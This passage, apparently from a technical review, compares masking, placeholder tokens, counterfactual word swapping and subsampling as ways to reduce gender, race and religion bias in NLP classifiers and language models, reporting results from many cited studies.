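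None of the methods reduced overall accuracy, which Garg and colleagues measured as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but it covered the whole Wikipedia test set, including comments with no identity word. On comments that contained one of the 35 words, the methods that closed the counterfactual gap wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but also caught fewer toxic ones.

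The last two rows of the table show how evenly those mistakes were spread across groups. For each pair of identity words, the researchers compared the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught, then averaged the differences. With the token, this true positive rate gap rose from 0.082 to 0.114, so protection from abuse became less equal. The same gap for harmless comments, the true negative rate gap, fell by more than half, so wrongful flagging became more equal. The loss term had nearly the same effect without a placeholder, so any method that makes the classifier ignore identity words seems to bring this trade-off.

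#### The placeholder becomes suspicious

A classifier also learns an association for the placeholder. On its own, the IDENTITY token scored 0.54 for toxicity. Garg and colleagues give the scores for five harmless sentences:

| Sentence | Ordinary | Token | Loss term, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
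| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian (held out) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary classifier would flag one of these sentences and the token classifier would flag four. This is probably because the token combines the training comments' associations with all 35 words. Words such as "gay" appear relatively often in toxic comments, which raises the shared token's toxicity score and therefore the score for "straight" as well. The loss-term classifier gave single identity words an average score of only 0.12. The five short sentences are an extreme case because they contain almost nothing except the identity word. On real comments, the token did reduce wrongful flagging.

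The script did not replace "Christian" because it was one of the 12 held-out words. The difference between the scores for "Jewish" and "Christian" grew from 0.24 before the edit to 0.45 after it. Applying a placeholder to an incomplete list can therefore widen the difference between two groups, because only one of them takes on the placeholder's associations, so a developer who masks some religions should mask all of them. Across all the held-out words, the average gap hardly changed (0.090 against 0.091).

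Even if the list of demographic words to mask is complete, the surrounding text can still reveal the group. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Masking "Christians" and "Jews" leaves "church" and "temple", which still identify the religion.

### Insults that depend on the group

The token also erases the difference between asymmetric counterfactuals, the pairs that should get different scores. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" both become "That's so [IDENTITY]", so no classifier can tell the insult from the harmless remark. Comments that rely on a stereotype about one group raise the same problem. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal predictions for such pairs can hurt the more vulnerable group by letting abuse of that group through.

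A developer might try to exempt such cases. Garg and colleagues reasoned that a harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it mentions, while a comment that is toxic only because of its target often becomes harmless when the target changes. They therefore tried applying the loss term to harmless comments alone. (They acknowledge exceptions: a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when it refers to "white power".)

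Exempting toxic comments from the penalty did not preserve their counterfactual gap, which fell from 0.241 to 0.029 with λ at 1. Training had made identity words such as "gay" and "straight" nearly interchangeable inside the network, in toxic comments as well as harmless ones. With λ at 5, the average similarity between the identity words' embeddings was 0.81, compared with 0.25 in the ordinary classifier, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way.

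To find out how this affected the detection of toxic comments, the researchers compared the full loss-term classifier (λ = 5) with the ordinary one on toxic comments containing identity words. The loss-term classifier missed 83 comments that the ordinary one had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, and none of the 20, had an asymmetric counterfactual.

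About a third of the new misses were comments whose toxicity depended on the group named. Garg and colleagues call this a large chunk of the loss, but the other 56 comments remain unexplained. They did not repeat the analysis for the placeholder token, which can't do any better on asymmetric pairs.

In *Fair hate speech detection through evaluation of social group counterfactuals*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020) proposed a narrower rule that requires equal predictions only when the sentence keeps a similar meaning after the group changes. A masking script could follow the same rule and leave "That's so gay" untouched, but it would first have to recognise the insult, which is a large part of what the classifier is trained to do.

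### Tags, broader terms and averaged embeddings

If one token is too blunt, a more informative replacement might work better. Badjatiya and colleagues compared several on hate speech, again with convolutional networks:

- Entity tags, such as PERSON or ORGANIZATION.
- Part-of-speech tags, such as NOUN.
- Broader terms from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so that "colour" stands above "red".
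- A random word with a similar embedding, which is closer to a swap than to a placeholder.
- A dummy tag whose embedding is the average of the original word and its nearest neighbours.

They tested each one on about 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them hateful. The sentences were built from templates such as "Being lesbian is ..." plus a kind or nasty adjective. For each identity word, they calculated the AUC on sentences with the word and an equal number without it, and added up how far these figures lay from the overall AUC. A lower total means the classifier works about equally well for every group.

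| Replacement (2019) | Total difference between groups | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.785 | 0.948 |
| Random similar word | 3.480 | 0.910 |
| Entity tags | 2.893 | 0.945 |
| None, but with extra harmless comments added | 1.699 | 0.957 |
| Broader terms, best of six settings | 1.634 | 0.958 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 1.053 | 0.958 |
| Averaged embedding | 0.629 | 0.971 |

The more informative replacements did not work best. Entity tags were slightly worse than no edit, probably because an entity tagger labels names, places and dates but leaves words like "gay" and "deaf" unchanged. Part-of-speech tags, which carry almost no information about the group, cut the differences by more than 60%. Some differences remained partly because the tagger marked "gay" as an adjective and most of the other words as nouns.

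The averaged embedding came first, but in practice it was close to a single generic token. In a separate test on Wikipedia comments, Badjatiya and colleagues fed the classifier each identity word by itself. After this edit, all the words received the same score, which they attributed to the list being mostly nouns. Their published averages imply that the shared score was about 0.45, compared with a mean of roughly 0.41 for the original words. This rise is much smaller than the one Garg and colleagues found for "straight", but in both cases words the classifier had treated as harmless score higher once they are grouped with more suspect ones.

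WordNet was less predictable. At the lowest setting, the script replaced both "gay" and "straight" with "homosexual", and it replaced "queer" with an anti-gay slur. "Sikh" became "disciple", and at higher settings "follower", "person" and finally "entity". "Muslim" reaches "person" in two steps and "Hindu" in three, so the same setting may turn "Muslim" into "person" but "Hindu" into something more specific. Somebody has to read the whole replacement table before using it, even though broader terms have the appeal of being real words.

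The study also identified suspect words automatically, by selecting those that occurred mainly in hateful comments or that the classifier scored as hateful on their own. The resulting lists contained words like "nerd", "basement" and "donkey". Results for these lists concern bias in a much wider sense, so the table above uses only the hand-made identity list.

### Names that should not affect the answer

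The case for placeholders is stronger when the hidden word should have no bearing on the label. For instance, whether a newspaper sentence contains a political claim, such as a call for a new law, shouldn't depend on who made it. In *Masking Actor Information Leads to Fairer Political Claims Detection*, Dayanik and Padó (2020) trained a German version of BERT on 959 newspaper articles about the 2015 immigration debate, which contained 1,841 claims. They found that the model was better at detecting claims by people and organisations that appeared often in the data.

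They replaced personal names with a placeholder, and in a second version also replaced personal pronouns with the same one. The table gives recall, the percentage of real claims that the model found, for claims that mention their source:

| Source's claims in the data | Unedited | Names masked | Names and pronouns masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| 2–3 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 82.7 |
| More than 3 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 77.2 |

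Masking also left overall performance stable. The F2 score, which combines precision and recall with more weight on recall, went from 63.7 to 63.8 with names masked and 64.1 with pronouns masked as well. Two methods that changed the training procedure instead of the text helped the rarest sources less. One of them, which gave rare sources more weight, lowered their recall to 72.1.

The rise from 74.5% to 81.4% for sources that appeared only once is a real gain, but it amounts to only about eight more claims out of 122. Masking names and pronouns also reversed the gap between frequent and rare sources. Frequent sources went from 3.5 points ahead of the rarest ones to 4.2 points behind. Dayanik and Padó aren't worried by the small loss for frequent sources, because newspapers repeat those sources' claims anyway.

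The masked models also did better on unfamiliar text. When Dayanik and Padó applied them to articles about nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster, F2 rose from 33.4 to 35.8 with names masked, and to 34.8 with names and pronouns masked. A model that has learned to rely on particular politicians' names has fewer cues to use when a debate involves different people. The toxicity experiments didn't test for this benefit, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of fairness. But the bias here concerns how often a source appears, not gender or race, so the study supports masking as a technique more than as a cure for demographic bias.

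Newer models are also sensitive to names. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, wrote one story in which Alejandro feeds an injured bird, the same story about a man called Jelani, and a third in which Alejandro eats the bird. They gave the stories to 14 models that turn text into embeddings. In 13 of them, the embeddings of the two Alejandro stories were more similar than those of the two stories about feeding the bird. Manchanda and Shivaswamy propose having a language model remove names before the embeddings are computed, so they support hiding names, but by deletion rather than with placeholders.

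### Neutral words in children's medical notes

Gender is harder to dismiss as irrelevant in medicine, where it can affect the risk of a disease. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) argue that swapping gendered words in clinical notes can create unrealistic combinations of symptoms, so they used neutral words instead. Their script replaces each name with "person1", "person2" and so on, treats spellings such as "Jonathan" and "Johnathan" as the same name, and changes "he" and "she" to "they".

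The preprint, posted in December 2024, uses notes from Cincinnati Children's Hospital. The researchers fine-tuned Clinical-BigBird, a model pretrained on medical text, to predict from earlier notes whether a child would be diagnosed with anxiety. They trained a separate model for each of five ages, with equal numbers of children with and without a diagnosis, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models averaged 61%, and they missed anxious girls more often than anxious boys, by 9 percentage points on average.

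Notes about boys were around 500 words longer, so Ive and colleagues also tested evening out the content. A script gave high scores to words that were frequent in one child's notes and rare elsewhere, averaged the scores for each sentence, and removed the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences. As a control, another version removed 20% at random. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model missed anxiety in girls than in boys, calculated from the rounded rates in the preprint.

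| Age | Unedited | Random sentences removed | Neutral words | Low-scoring sentences removed | Neutral words and low-scoring sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| 15 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

Ive and colleagues report that the gap grew by 0.8 points on average when the text used neutral words alone. Accuracy rose by about half a point, but it rose by the same amount when the script removed sentences at random, so there is no reason to credit the neutral words.

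The study's headline result is a reduction in bias of "up to 27%". The sentence filter alone produced that reduction, narrowing the 9-point gap by 2.4 points. Adding neutral words to the filter gave a slightly smaller reduction of 2.2 points, or about 24%. The study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in March 2026. In its announcement, *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety* (2026), Cincinnati Children's credits the two edits together with the 27%, but the preprint's numbers don't support giving the neutral words a share of it.

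At age 5, the filter cut the gap between girls and boys in missed cases from 13 percentage points to 2, but almost entirely because the model missed more boys. It missed 34% of anxious boys instead of 24%, while the figure for girls went from 37% to 36%. The neutral words had a larger effect of this kind at age 12, where they raised the share of anxious girls the model missed from 36% to 68%. False alarms also dropped sharply, so the edit had mainly made the model predict anxiety less often. Removing sentences at random moved the gap by up to 4 points, so an average change of 0.8 points is hard to distinguish from noise.

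Some evidence favours neutral words. Models trained on unedited text made uncertain predictions, with a probability between 40% and 60%, more often for girls than for boys. The sentence filter halved that difference, and combining the filter with neutral words removed it.

The test may also have understated the edit's benefit. Ive and colleagues edited the training notes but tested the models on unedited notes, which contained "she" and "he" even though the training text mostly lacked them. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already found that a network trained without gender words can put more weight on them when they reappear. A hospital could run the same editing script on new notes, but the preprint doesn't report results for notes edited this way.

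### Hiding a word only partly

Masking removes useful evidence along with the bias, and a developer often can't tell the two apart beforehand. *DBR* (2025) raises this problem for all shortcut words, meaning words that a model relies on too heavily, whether demographic or not. Masking the ones that are useful evidence damages the text's meaning. *DBR* proposes "soft masking", which takes into account the estimated probability that each training example contains a shortcut, instead of masking every suspect word completely.

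Fayyazi and colleagues apply a similar compromise to large language models while they generate text, with no retraining. The model reads the original prompt and a masked copy side by side. For each possible next word it produces two scores, or logits, and the method blends them:

$$\hat{z} = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{masked}}$$

Suppose the model gives "nurse" a score of 3 after a prompt about a woman and 1 after the masked prompt (both numbers are invented). With λ at 0.5, the blended score is 2. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves the scores from those of the original prompt to those of the masked prompt. The method then normally chooses only words that are likely enough under both the blended scores and the masked prompt, using a cut-off set in advance on separate text.

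Across six models, this blend reduced standard measures of bias by 30% to 55%, with a median of 38%. Accuracy on reasoning tasks changed no more than it normally does between runs, and computation increased by less than 11%. The blend avoids the all-or-nothing choice that caused problems in the toxicity classifiers, because the model still has access to the word "gay" when a sentence contains it. The method still depends on finding the right words to mask. Fayyazi and colleagues let the user list them or have an entity tagger find them, and they caution that the method can't detect every form of implicit bias.

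## The case for swapping words within a category

Deletion and placeholders are meant to hide a person's group, while swapping leaves it visible but makes it useless for predicting the label. Swapping therefore avoids a problem De-Arteaga and colleagues found with deletion, where a network put extra weight on "she" when the word reappeared in new biographies. Text balanced by swapping contains "he" and "she" equally often in every occupation, so a classifier can learn to ignore them, and new text doesn't have to be edited before it is classified.

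Swapped text also stays close to ordinary language. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) warn in *How Far Can It Go?* that deleting words can change a text's grammar, so that the training text no longer resembles the text a model has to handle. A swapped sentence such as "He finished his residency" avoids this problem, though swapped text may still be unnatural in other ways. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that plain word swaps ignore the social context of gender, and they use a larger language model to rewrite each swapped sentence.

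### Augmentation and substitution

If a training set has 100 biographies of surgeons, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she", the result of a paired swap depends on what the developer does with the swapped copies.

| Training text | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80 | 20 |
| Swapped copies only | 20 | 80 |
| Augmentation (originals plus swapped copies) | 100 | 100 |
| Substitution (each biography swapped with probability one half) | 50 expected | 50 expected |

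Augmentation keeps the 80 original "he" biographies and adds swapped copies of the 20 "she" biographies, which makes 100 "he" biographies. Substitution swaps the words in each biography with a probability of one half. On average, 40 of the 80 stay "he" and 10 of the 20 become "he", which makes 50.

The coin tosses can leave a rare occupation unbalanced by chance, whereas augmentation always balances exactly. With 10 biographies, about a third of all draws give a split of 7 to 3 or worse. With 100 biographies, the number of "he" biographies has a standard deviation of only 5.

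One drawback of augmentation is that it doubles the training text. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out another in *It's All in the Name*. The resulting text has odd statistics: almost every word occurs an even number of times, and there are far fewer distinct words than in natural text of the same length. To avoid this, they proposed substitution, applied to whole documents so that each person's gender stays the same throughout. In their tests for gender stereotypes, substitution usually did slightly better than augmentation, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

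Duplicates may also hurt a classifier. According to *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), adding a pronoun-swapped copy of each sentence shrank the accuracy gap between men and women to 0.7 percentage points but lowered overall accuracy to 95.6%. The paper attributes the drop to the many near-duplicate examples.

### Categories with more than two members

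Unlike "he", "Christian" has no obvious counterpart. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) work with five religions and three age groups, and note that few swapping methods can handle a category with more than two groups.

Suppose 100 biographies of charity directors each mention one religion: 60 say "Christian", and 10 each say "Buddhist", "Hindu", "Jewish" and "Muslim" (all invented numbers). The developer can make a copy for every religion or draw a replacement at random. These are the expected results:

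| Method | Total | "Christian" | Each other religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Augmentation, one version for every religion | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Augmentation, one copy with a different religion | 200 | 70 | 32.5 |
| Substitution, random draw from all five | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Substitution, random draw from the other four | 100 | 10 | 22.5 |

Random swapping balances the groups only if the original word can also be picked. A script that always picks a different religion makes the most common one the rarest. Keeping the original text and adding one randomly swapped copy reduces the imbalance but leaves "Christian" more than twice as common as any other religion.

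Full augmentation also enlarges the dataset quickly when a developer swaps words in several categories at once. Two genders, five religions and three age groups give 30 versions of every biography that mentions all three categories, so 100 such biographies become 3,000, while substitution keeps the total at 100.

In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) randomly sample pairs of identity words and use both one-way and two-way replacement. Replacing "men" with "women" in one direction turns "men and women" into "women and women", while a two-way swap gives "women and men".

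### Coreference and abusive tweets

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, named the method counterfactual data augmentation. For a dataset D of texts x with labels y, and a function c that swaps the gendered words, the new training set is

$$D \cup \{(c(x),\, y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

The label y stays the same in both copies, so the training data itself shows that gender should not change the answer.

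The researchers tested the method on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. A coreference system gives a score for linking "doctor" to "he" in "The doctor ran because he is late". They replaced "he" with "she", recorded the change in the score, and averaged the differences over sentences and occupations. They also tested a language model by comparing how likely it was to continue "He is a" and "She is a" with each occupation.

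The table shows the results. F1 measures accuracy, and perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

| Model (2018) | Bias before | Bias after | Performance before | Performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, fixed word embeddings | 3.00 | 1.03 | F1 67.20 | F1 67.40 |
| Coreference, trainable word embeddings | 2.95 | 0.93 | F1 69.10 | F1 69.02 |
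| Language model, words about named people exempt | 0.054 | 0.029 | Perplexity 83.39 | Perplexity 84.03 |
| Language model, every listed word swapped | 0.054 | 0.008 | Perplexity 83.39 | Perplexity 83.63 |

Swapping removed about two thirds of the bias in both coreference systems with almost no loss in performance. The bias test uses the same kind of swap as the training copies, so it measures exactly what the systems learn from those copies. The performance figures are stronger evidence because they come from unedited text.

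The exemption for named people is meant to stop "Queen Elizabeth" from becoming "King Elizabeth". In the language model, it also lowered the reduction in bias from 85% to 46%.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) developed a similar method at the same time in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Three coreference systems scored 21.1 F1 points higher on average when a pronoun matched the stereotype for an occupation than when it didn't. Adding swapped copies to the training text and editing the word embeddings together removed this difference without significantly affecting results on standard tests.

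Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied Zhao and colleagues' word pairs to a classifier for sexist tweets. In its training set of 18,000 tweets, the sexist tweets mentioned women far more often than the harmless ones did, and a classifier trained on this set could label "You are a good woman" as sexist.

The bias test used 1,152 sentences built from templates, half about men and half about women. The false positive gap below is the difference between the two genders in how often the classifier flags harmless sentences, and the false negative gap is the difference in how often it misses abusive ones. AUC is measured on real tweets.

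| Classifier (2018) | False positive gap | False negative gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.263 → 0.104 | 0.305 → 0.164 | 0.906 → 0.898 |
| Recurrent | 0.254 → 0.040 | 0.301 → 0.044 | 0.887 → 0.879 |
| Recurrent with attention | 0.306 → 0.098 | 0.315 → 0.114 | 0.890 → 0.879 |

Swapping cut the recurrent network's gaps by about 85%. Debiased word embeddings had little effect on their own, but combining them with swapping reduced the false negative gap to 0.006 and lowered AUC by 0.014 in total.

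These figures make the classifier look somewhat better than it is. On the template sentences, the recurrent network's AUC rose only from 0.633 to 0.657, where 0.5 is chance. It made many mistakes, though almost equally often about men and women.

Swapping does not always work this well. Garg and colleagues' toxicity experiments used 35 identity words instead of gender pairs, and adding swapped examples to the training data barely reduced the counterfactual gap on real comments.

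### Pairing first names

Names reveal gender as clearly as pronouns do, and early swapping scripts had no good way to handle them. Some replaced names with placeholders. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, gives the example "Mary likes her mother Jan", which becomes "E1 likes his father E2". But *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that real text contains names, so a model may still treat people differently because of them.

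Lu and colleagues' solution was to leave gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues show how this can backfire, using a text that describes Tom as a powerful executive and then calls him "he". The script doesn't change "he", so the added copy is identical to the original, and the training text links "he" with "executive" twice instead of once.

They also swapped names. From US Social Security records, they took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender and counted how many boys and how many girls had received each one. They then used an algorithm called the Hungarian method to pair the names so that the total distance between these counts was as small as possible.

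Names have to be paired by both frequency and gender association. Matching on frequency alone might pair "Taylor", which both men and women use, with "John", so a male Taylor would become a John and his gender would not change. Matching on gender association alone might pair "James" with the rare name "Sybil". "Sybil" would then appear mostly in contexts copied from men, and the model could learn a new association between the name and male contexts. A separate program that recognises names prevents the script from changing "rose" or "mark" when they are ordinary words.

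Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the method on word embeddings trained on newspaper text and on Wikipedia. They took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender in the unedited text, clustered them, and measured how closely the clusters matched the words' original gender associations. Substitution with paired names reduced this match by 58% on the newspaper text and 39% on Wikipedia, an average of 49%. Swapping words but leaving names unchanged had much less effect.

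However, a classifier trained on some of the strongly gendered words could still identify the original gender association of others 88.9% of the time on Wikipedia, so swapping had scattered the clusters without removing most of the gender information.

The same study provides good evidence for making gender uninformative instead of erasing it. The researchers tested the embeddings on legitimate analogies, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". The unedited newspaper embeddings got 9.3% wrong. Removing the gender component from the embeddings raised the error rate to at least 27.1%, while the swapping methods lowered it to below 9.3%.

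In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) also found that swapping names reduced gender bias more than anonymising them did. They tested four pretrained language models on 4,008 coreference examples.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In English, changing a person's gender in a sentence usually affects only a few nouns and pronouns. In Spanish, it also affects articles and adjectives, so "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) needs four changes to become "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". In Hebrew, verbs can change too.

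Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated these changes in four steps:

1. A parser identifies each word's grammatical role and the links between words.
2. The script changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. A statistical model works out which other words have to change.
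4. Another model produces the new word forms.

The third step chooses the most probable set of grammatical tags m for the sentence, given its parse tree T and parts of speech p:

$$\Pr(m \mid T, p) \propto \prod_{(i,j,\ell) \in T} \phi_i(m_i)\,\psi(m_i, m_j \mid p_i, p_j, \ell)$$

Here ψ is high when two linked words, such as an adjective and its noun, agree, and φ is high when a word keeps its original tag. The formula therefore changes only as many words as agreement requires.

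Excluding the noun itself, the method produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, compared with 86% and 84% for simple hand-written rules. The rules missed more of the words that needed to change, and missing such a word leaves the sentence ungrammatical.

The researchers then trained language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, with swapped copies added. They measured stereotyping as the logarithm of how many times more likely a model was to produce a masculine phrase than its feminine equivalent, so zero means no preference. On average, the method reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

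For the phrase "the good engineer", a Spanish model trained on the original text had a stereotyping score of 3.7, compared with 2.0 for one trained with the full method. A naive swap, which skips the agreement step, did not reduce the model's preference for the masculine phrase, and it made the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" more likely than the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

The method still fails when a sentence describes one person with two nouns. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it may change "ingeniero" and leave "escritor" masculine, because two nouns joined by "and" often refer to different people.

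### A rule-based swap from 2026

Rule-based swaps are still in use. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) use one in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* to train a language model to answer people of different genders and races equally well. Their script replaces whole words from a fixed list and makes all the replacements in one pass, so "men and women" becomes "women and men". For race, it swaps only "black" and "white".

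The word "her" needs extra rules because it can correspond to "him" or "his". The script chooses "him" after verbs such as "gave" or before words such as "tomorrow", and "his" otherwise. These examples follow the published rules:

| Original | Swapped |
|---|---|
| The nurse gave her a form and checked her pulse. | The nurse gave him a form and checked his pulse. |
| Mr. Jones sold his car. | Ms. Jones sold her car. |
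| A Black lawyer toured the White House. | A White lawyer toured the White House. |
| Emily says she is tired. | Emily says he is tired. |

The script leaves phrases such as "White House", "Black Friday" and "white wine" unchanged, along with quotations, computer code and web addresses. The pronoun rules depend only on the neighbouring words, so a second swap applies them in reverse and restores the original text. A developer can use this to check that the swap has lost nothing.

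Demir and colleagues swapped words in the model's own responses during reinforcement learning, rather than in a stored corpus. Here, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's gender or race.

The reward model was biased. It scored the same answer higher under the white prompt than under the black one in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher under the male prompt than under the female one in 73.8%. A difference in score between answers to a man and to a woman could therefore come from the prompt instead of the answer.

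Swapping makes a fair comparison possible. The script rewrites the model's answers to a man so that they refer to a woman. The reward model then scores both these answers and the model's original answers to the woman under the woman's prompt. Training penalises any difference between the two average scores, and does the same under the man's prompt.

One test of this method used Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. The swap-based method made the answers about as helpful, and they received the highest average score for equal treatment from three other language models. A simpler method, which averaged each answer's scores under the two prompts, produced whole paragraphs of unrequested comments about gender or race.

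None of the methods made the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, the training data also included questions for which gender or race mattered. The swap-based method again improved the judges' scores for equal treatment, but the gap between groups on a test of yes-or-no decisions about people was as large as with ordinary training. The model also gave fewer correct answers to questions that called for treating groups differently.

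### Words that a script cannot swap well

Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention "breastfeed" and "uterus" as words that cannot be paired. A list can also miss spelling variants, as when it pairs "dad" with "mom" but omits "mum".

A bad pair can do more harm than a missing one. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", so a script using it would turn "She is the manager" into "He is the manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this pair preserves a male meaning of "manager" that English has largely lost. The list also pairs "governor" with "matron", so a sentence about a governor signing a bill would become one about a matron signing it.

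Software can find more pairs, but a person still has to check them. Wadhwa and colleagues started with ten known pairs and looked up the ten words closest to each member in a set of word embeddings. They combined these into new pairs and kept the ones whose members shared enough close neighbours. Their examples include "father" and "mother", but also "guy" and "wife", and "boy" and "person". They had also tried completing analogies, but because "person" is close to "man", this produced supposed identity words such as "each" and "whether".

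Words with several meanings cause other errors. In Spanish, "alemán" can mean a German man or the German language, and Zmigrod and colleagues had no way to tell which was meant. Demir and colleagues solve this problem for "White House" with a list of protected phrases, but a list can't include every phrase in which "black" or "white" is just a colour.

Their script also leaves names unchanged, which is why Emily becomes "he" in the table above. Hall Maudslay and colleagues' name pairs would fix that sentence, but they cover only names in US records and leave out most nicknames. The researchers suggest that name swaps might reduce racial bias too, but expect suitable pairs to be hard to find.

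Some traits have no natural opposite. A list of male and female word pairs leaves out non-binary people. Age is a matter of degree, and Görge and colleagues concede that their three age groups are somewhat artificial. Medical facts can also rule out a swap. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, excluded 22 cases from its gender swaps because they involved conditions such as pregnancy and prostate complaints.

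With asymmetric counterfactuals, even a correct swap produces a wrong label, because the copy keeps the original's label. If moderators marked "That's so gay" as toxic, augmentation adds "That's so straight" to the training set and marks it as toxic too.

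## The case that editing words is not enough

All three edits depend on a list of words, and critics argue that no list can cover everything that reveals a person's group, including topic, spelling, grammar and life story. In 2018 Elazar and Goldberg trained a model ten times to hide the race of people who wrote tweets, then trained a classifier on each version to recover it. At least nine of the ten classifiers correctly labelled the writer of "Going over Bae house" as Black and the writer of "I want to be tan again" as white, though neither tweet contains a racial term.

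Biographies also reveal gender after their names and gendered words are edited. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) replaced every first name in Bias in Bios with "Sam" and used a dictionary to neutralise the gendered words. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to predict gender, and it was right 99% of the time on the original text and 90% on the neutral text. The simpler classifiers of De-Arteaga and colleagues had scored less than 70% in 2019, though on a balanced sample and with different edits.

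Some of this leakage is unavoidable. Jourdan and colleagues calculate that anyone who knew only a person's occupation could guess the gender correctly 62% of the time, because men and women in the dataset hold different jobs. A perfect occupation classifier would therefore leak at least that much. Critics worry about the rest of the leakage, because a model that can infer that a biography describes a woman can still be biased against female surgeons, just as it was when the text included "she".

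### Which link each remedy breaks

The invented training set from earlier has 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women, and 1,000 nurses, 900 of them women. If the proxy word "children" appears in 40% of women's biographies and 10% of men's, whatever their job, it doesn't help distinguish nurses from surgeons among women alone or among men alone. But because most of the nurses are women, it appears in 370 nurses' biographies and only about 144 surgeons', so its presence multiplies the odds that a biography is a nurse's by about 2.6.

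The table shows what happens to each link. The swap is a paired swap with augmentation. Subsampling drops biographies at random until each occupation has as many men as women.

| Training text | "she" among nurses / surgeons | "children" among nurses / surgeons | "children" in "she" texts / "he" texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% / 15% | 37% / 14% | 40% / 10% |
| Pronouns deleted | none | 37% / 14% | no pronouns left |
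| Swapped copies added | 50% / 50% | 37% / 14% | 26% / 26% |
| Subsampled | 50% / 50% | 25% / 25% | 40% / 10% |

Deletion removes "she" but leaves "children" as strong a sign of "nurse" as before. It can even make the classifier rely more on "children" as a proxy for gender. A classifier that weighs all the words together gives "children" no weight while "she" is present, because the word adds nothing about the job once the gender is known. Without "she", "children" becomes the best remaining predictor. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a similar shift when their network put more weight on "women" after they deleted the pronouns. A placeholder has the same weakness, since [PRONOUN] gives the classifier no information and "children" stays in the text.

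Swapping breaks the link between "children" and "she", so a classifier can't learn from this text that biographies mentioning children are usually about women. But "children" still predicts "nurse", and that is enough for the classifier to misjudge female surgeons more often than male ones, because real female surgeons in this example mention children four times as often.

Subsampling keeps 100 women and 100 men among the nurses, and 146 of each among the surgeons. "Children" then appears in a quarter of the biographies for both jobs. A classifier could still use the word to guess gender, but the guess would no longer help it predict the job.

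Subsampling leaves only 492 of the 2,000 biographies, and the developer has to know everyone's gender, which a word-editing script does not require. It also can't neutralise a word that female nurses use more often than female surgeons do, because that word is evidence about the job as well as about gender.

### Subsampling against deletion

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* compared the two remedies in 2022. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of Bias in Bios: the original, one with names and gendered words deleted, a subsampled one, which drops biographies of the more common gender, and an oversampled one, which repeats biographies of the rarer gender. They trained the model ten times on each version and tested it on equal numbers of men and women in every occupation.

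After deletion, a classifier could identify gender from the model's internal representation with 68.8% accuracy, down from 90.7%. The researchers compared all four versions using a compression score, which measures how much such a classifier's predictions shorten a coded list of everyone's gender. A higher score means gender is easier to extract.

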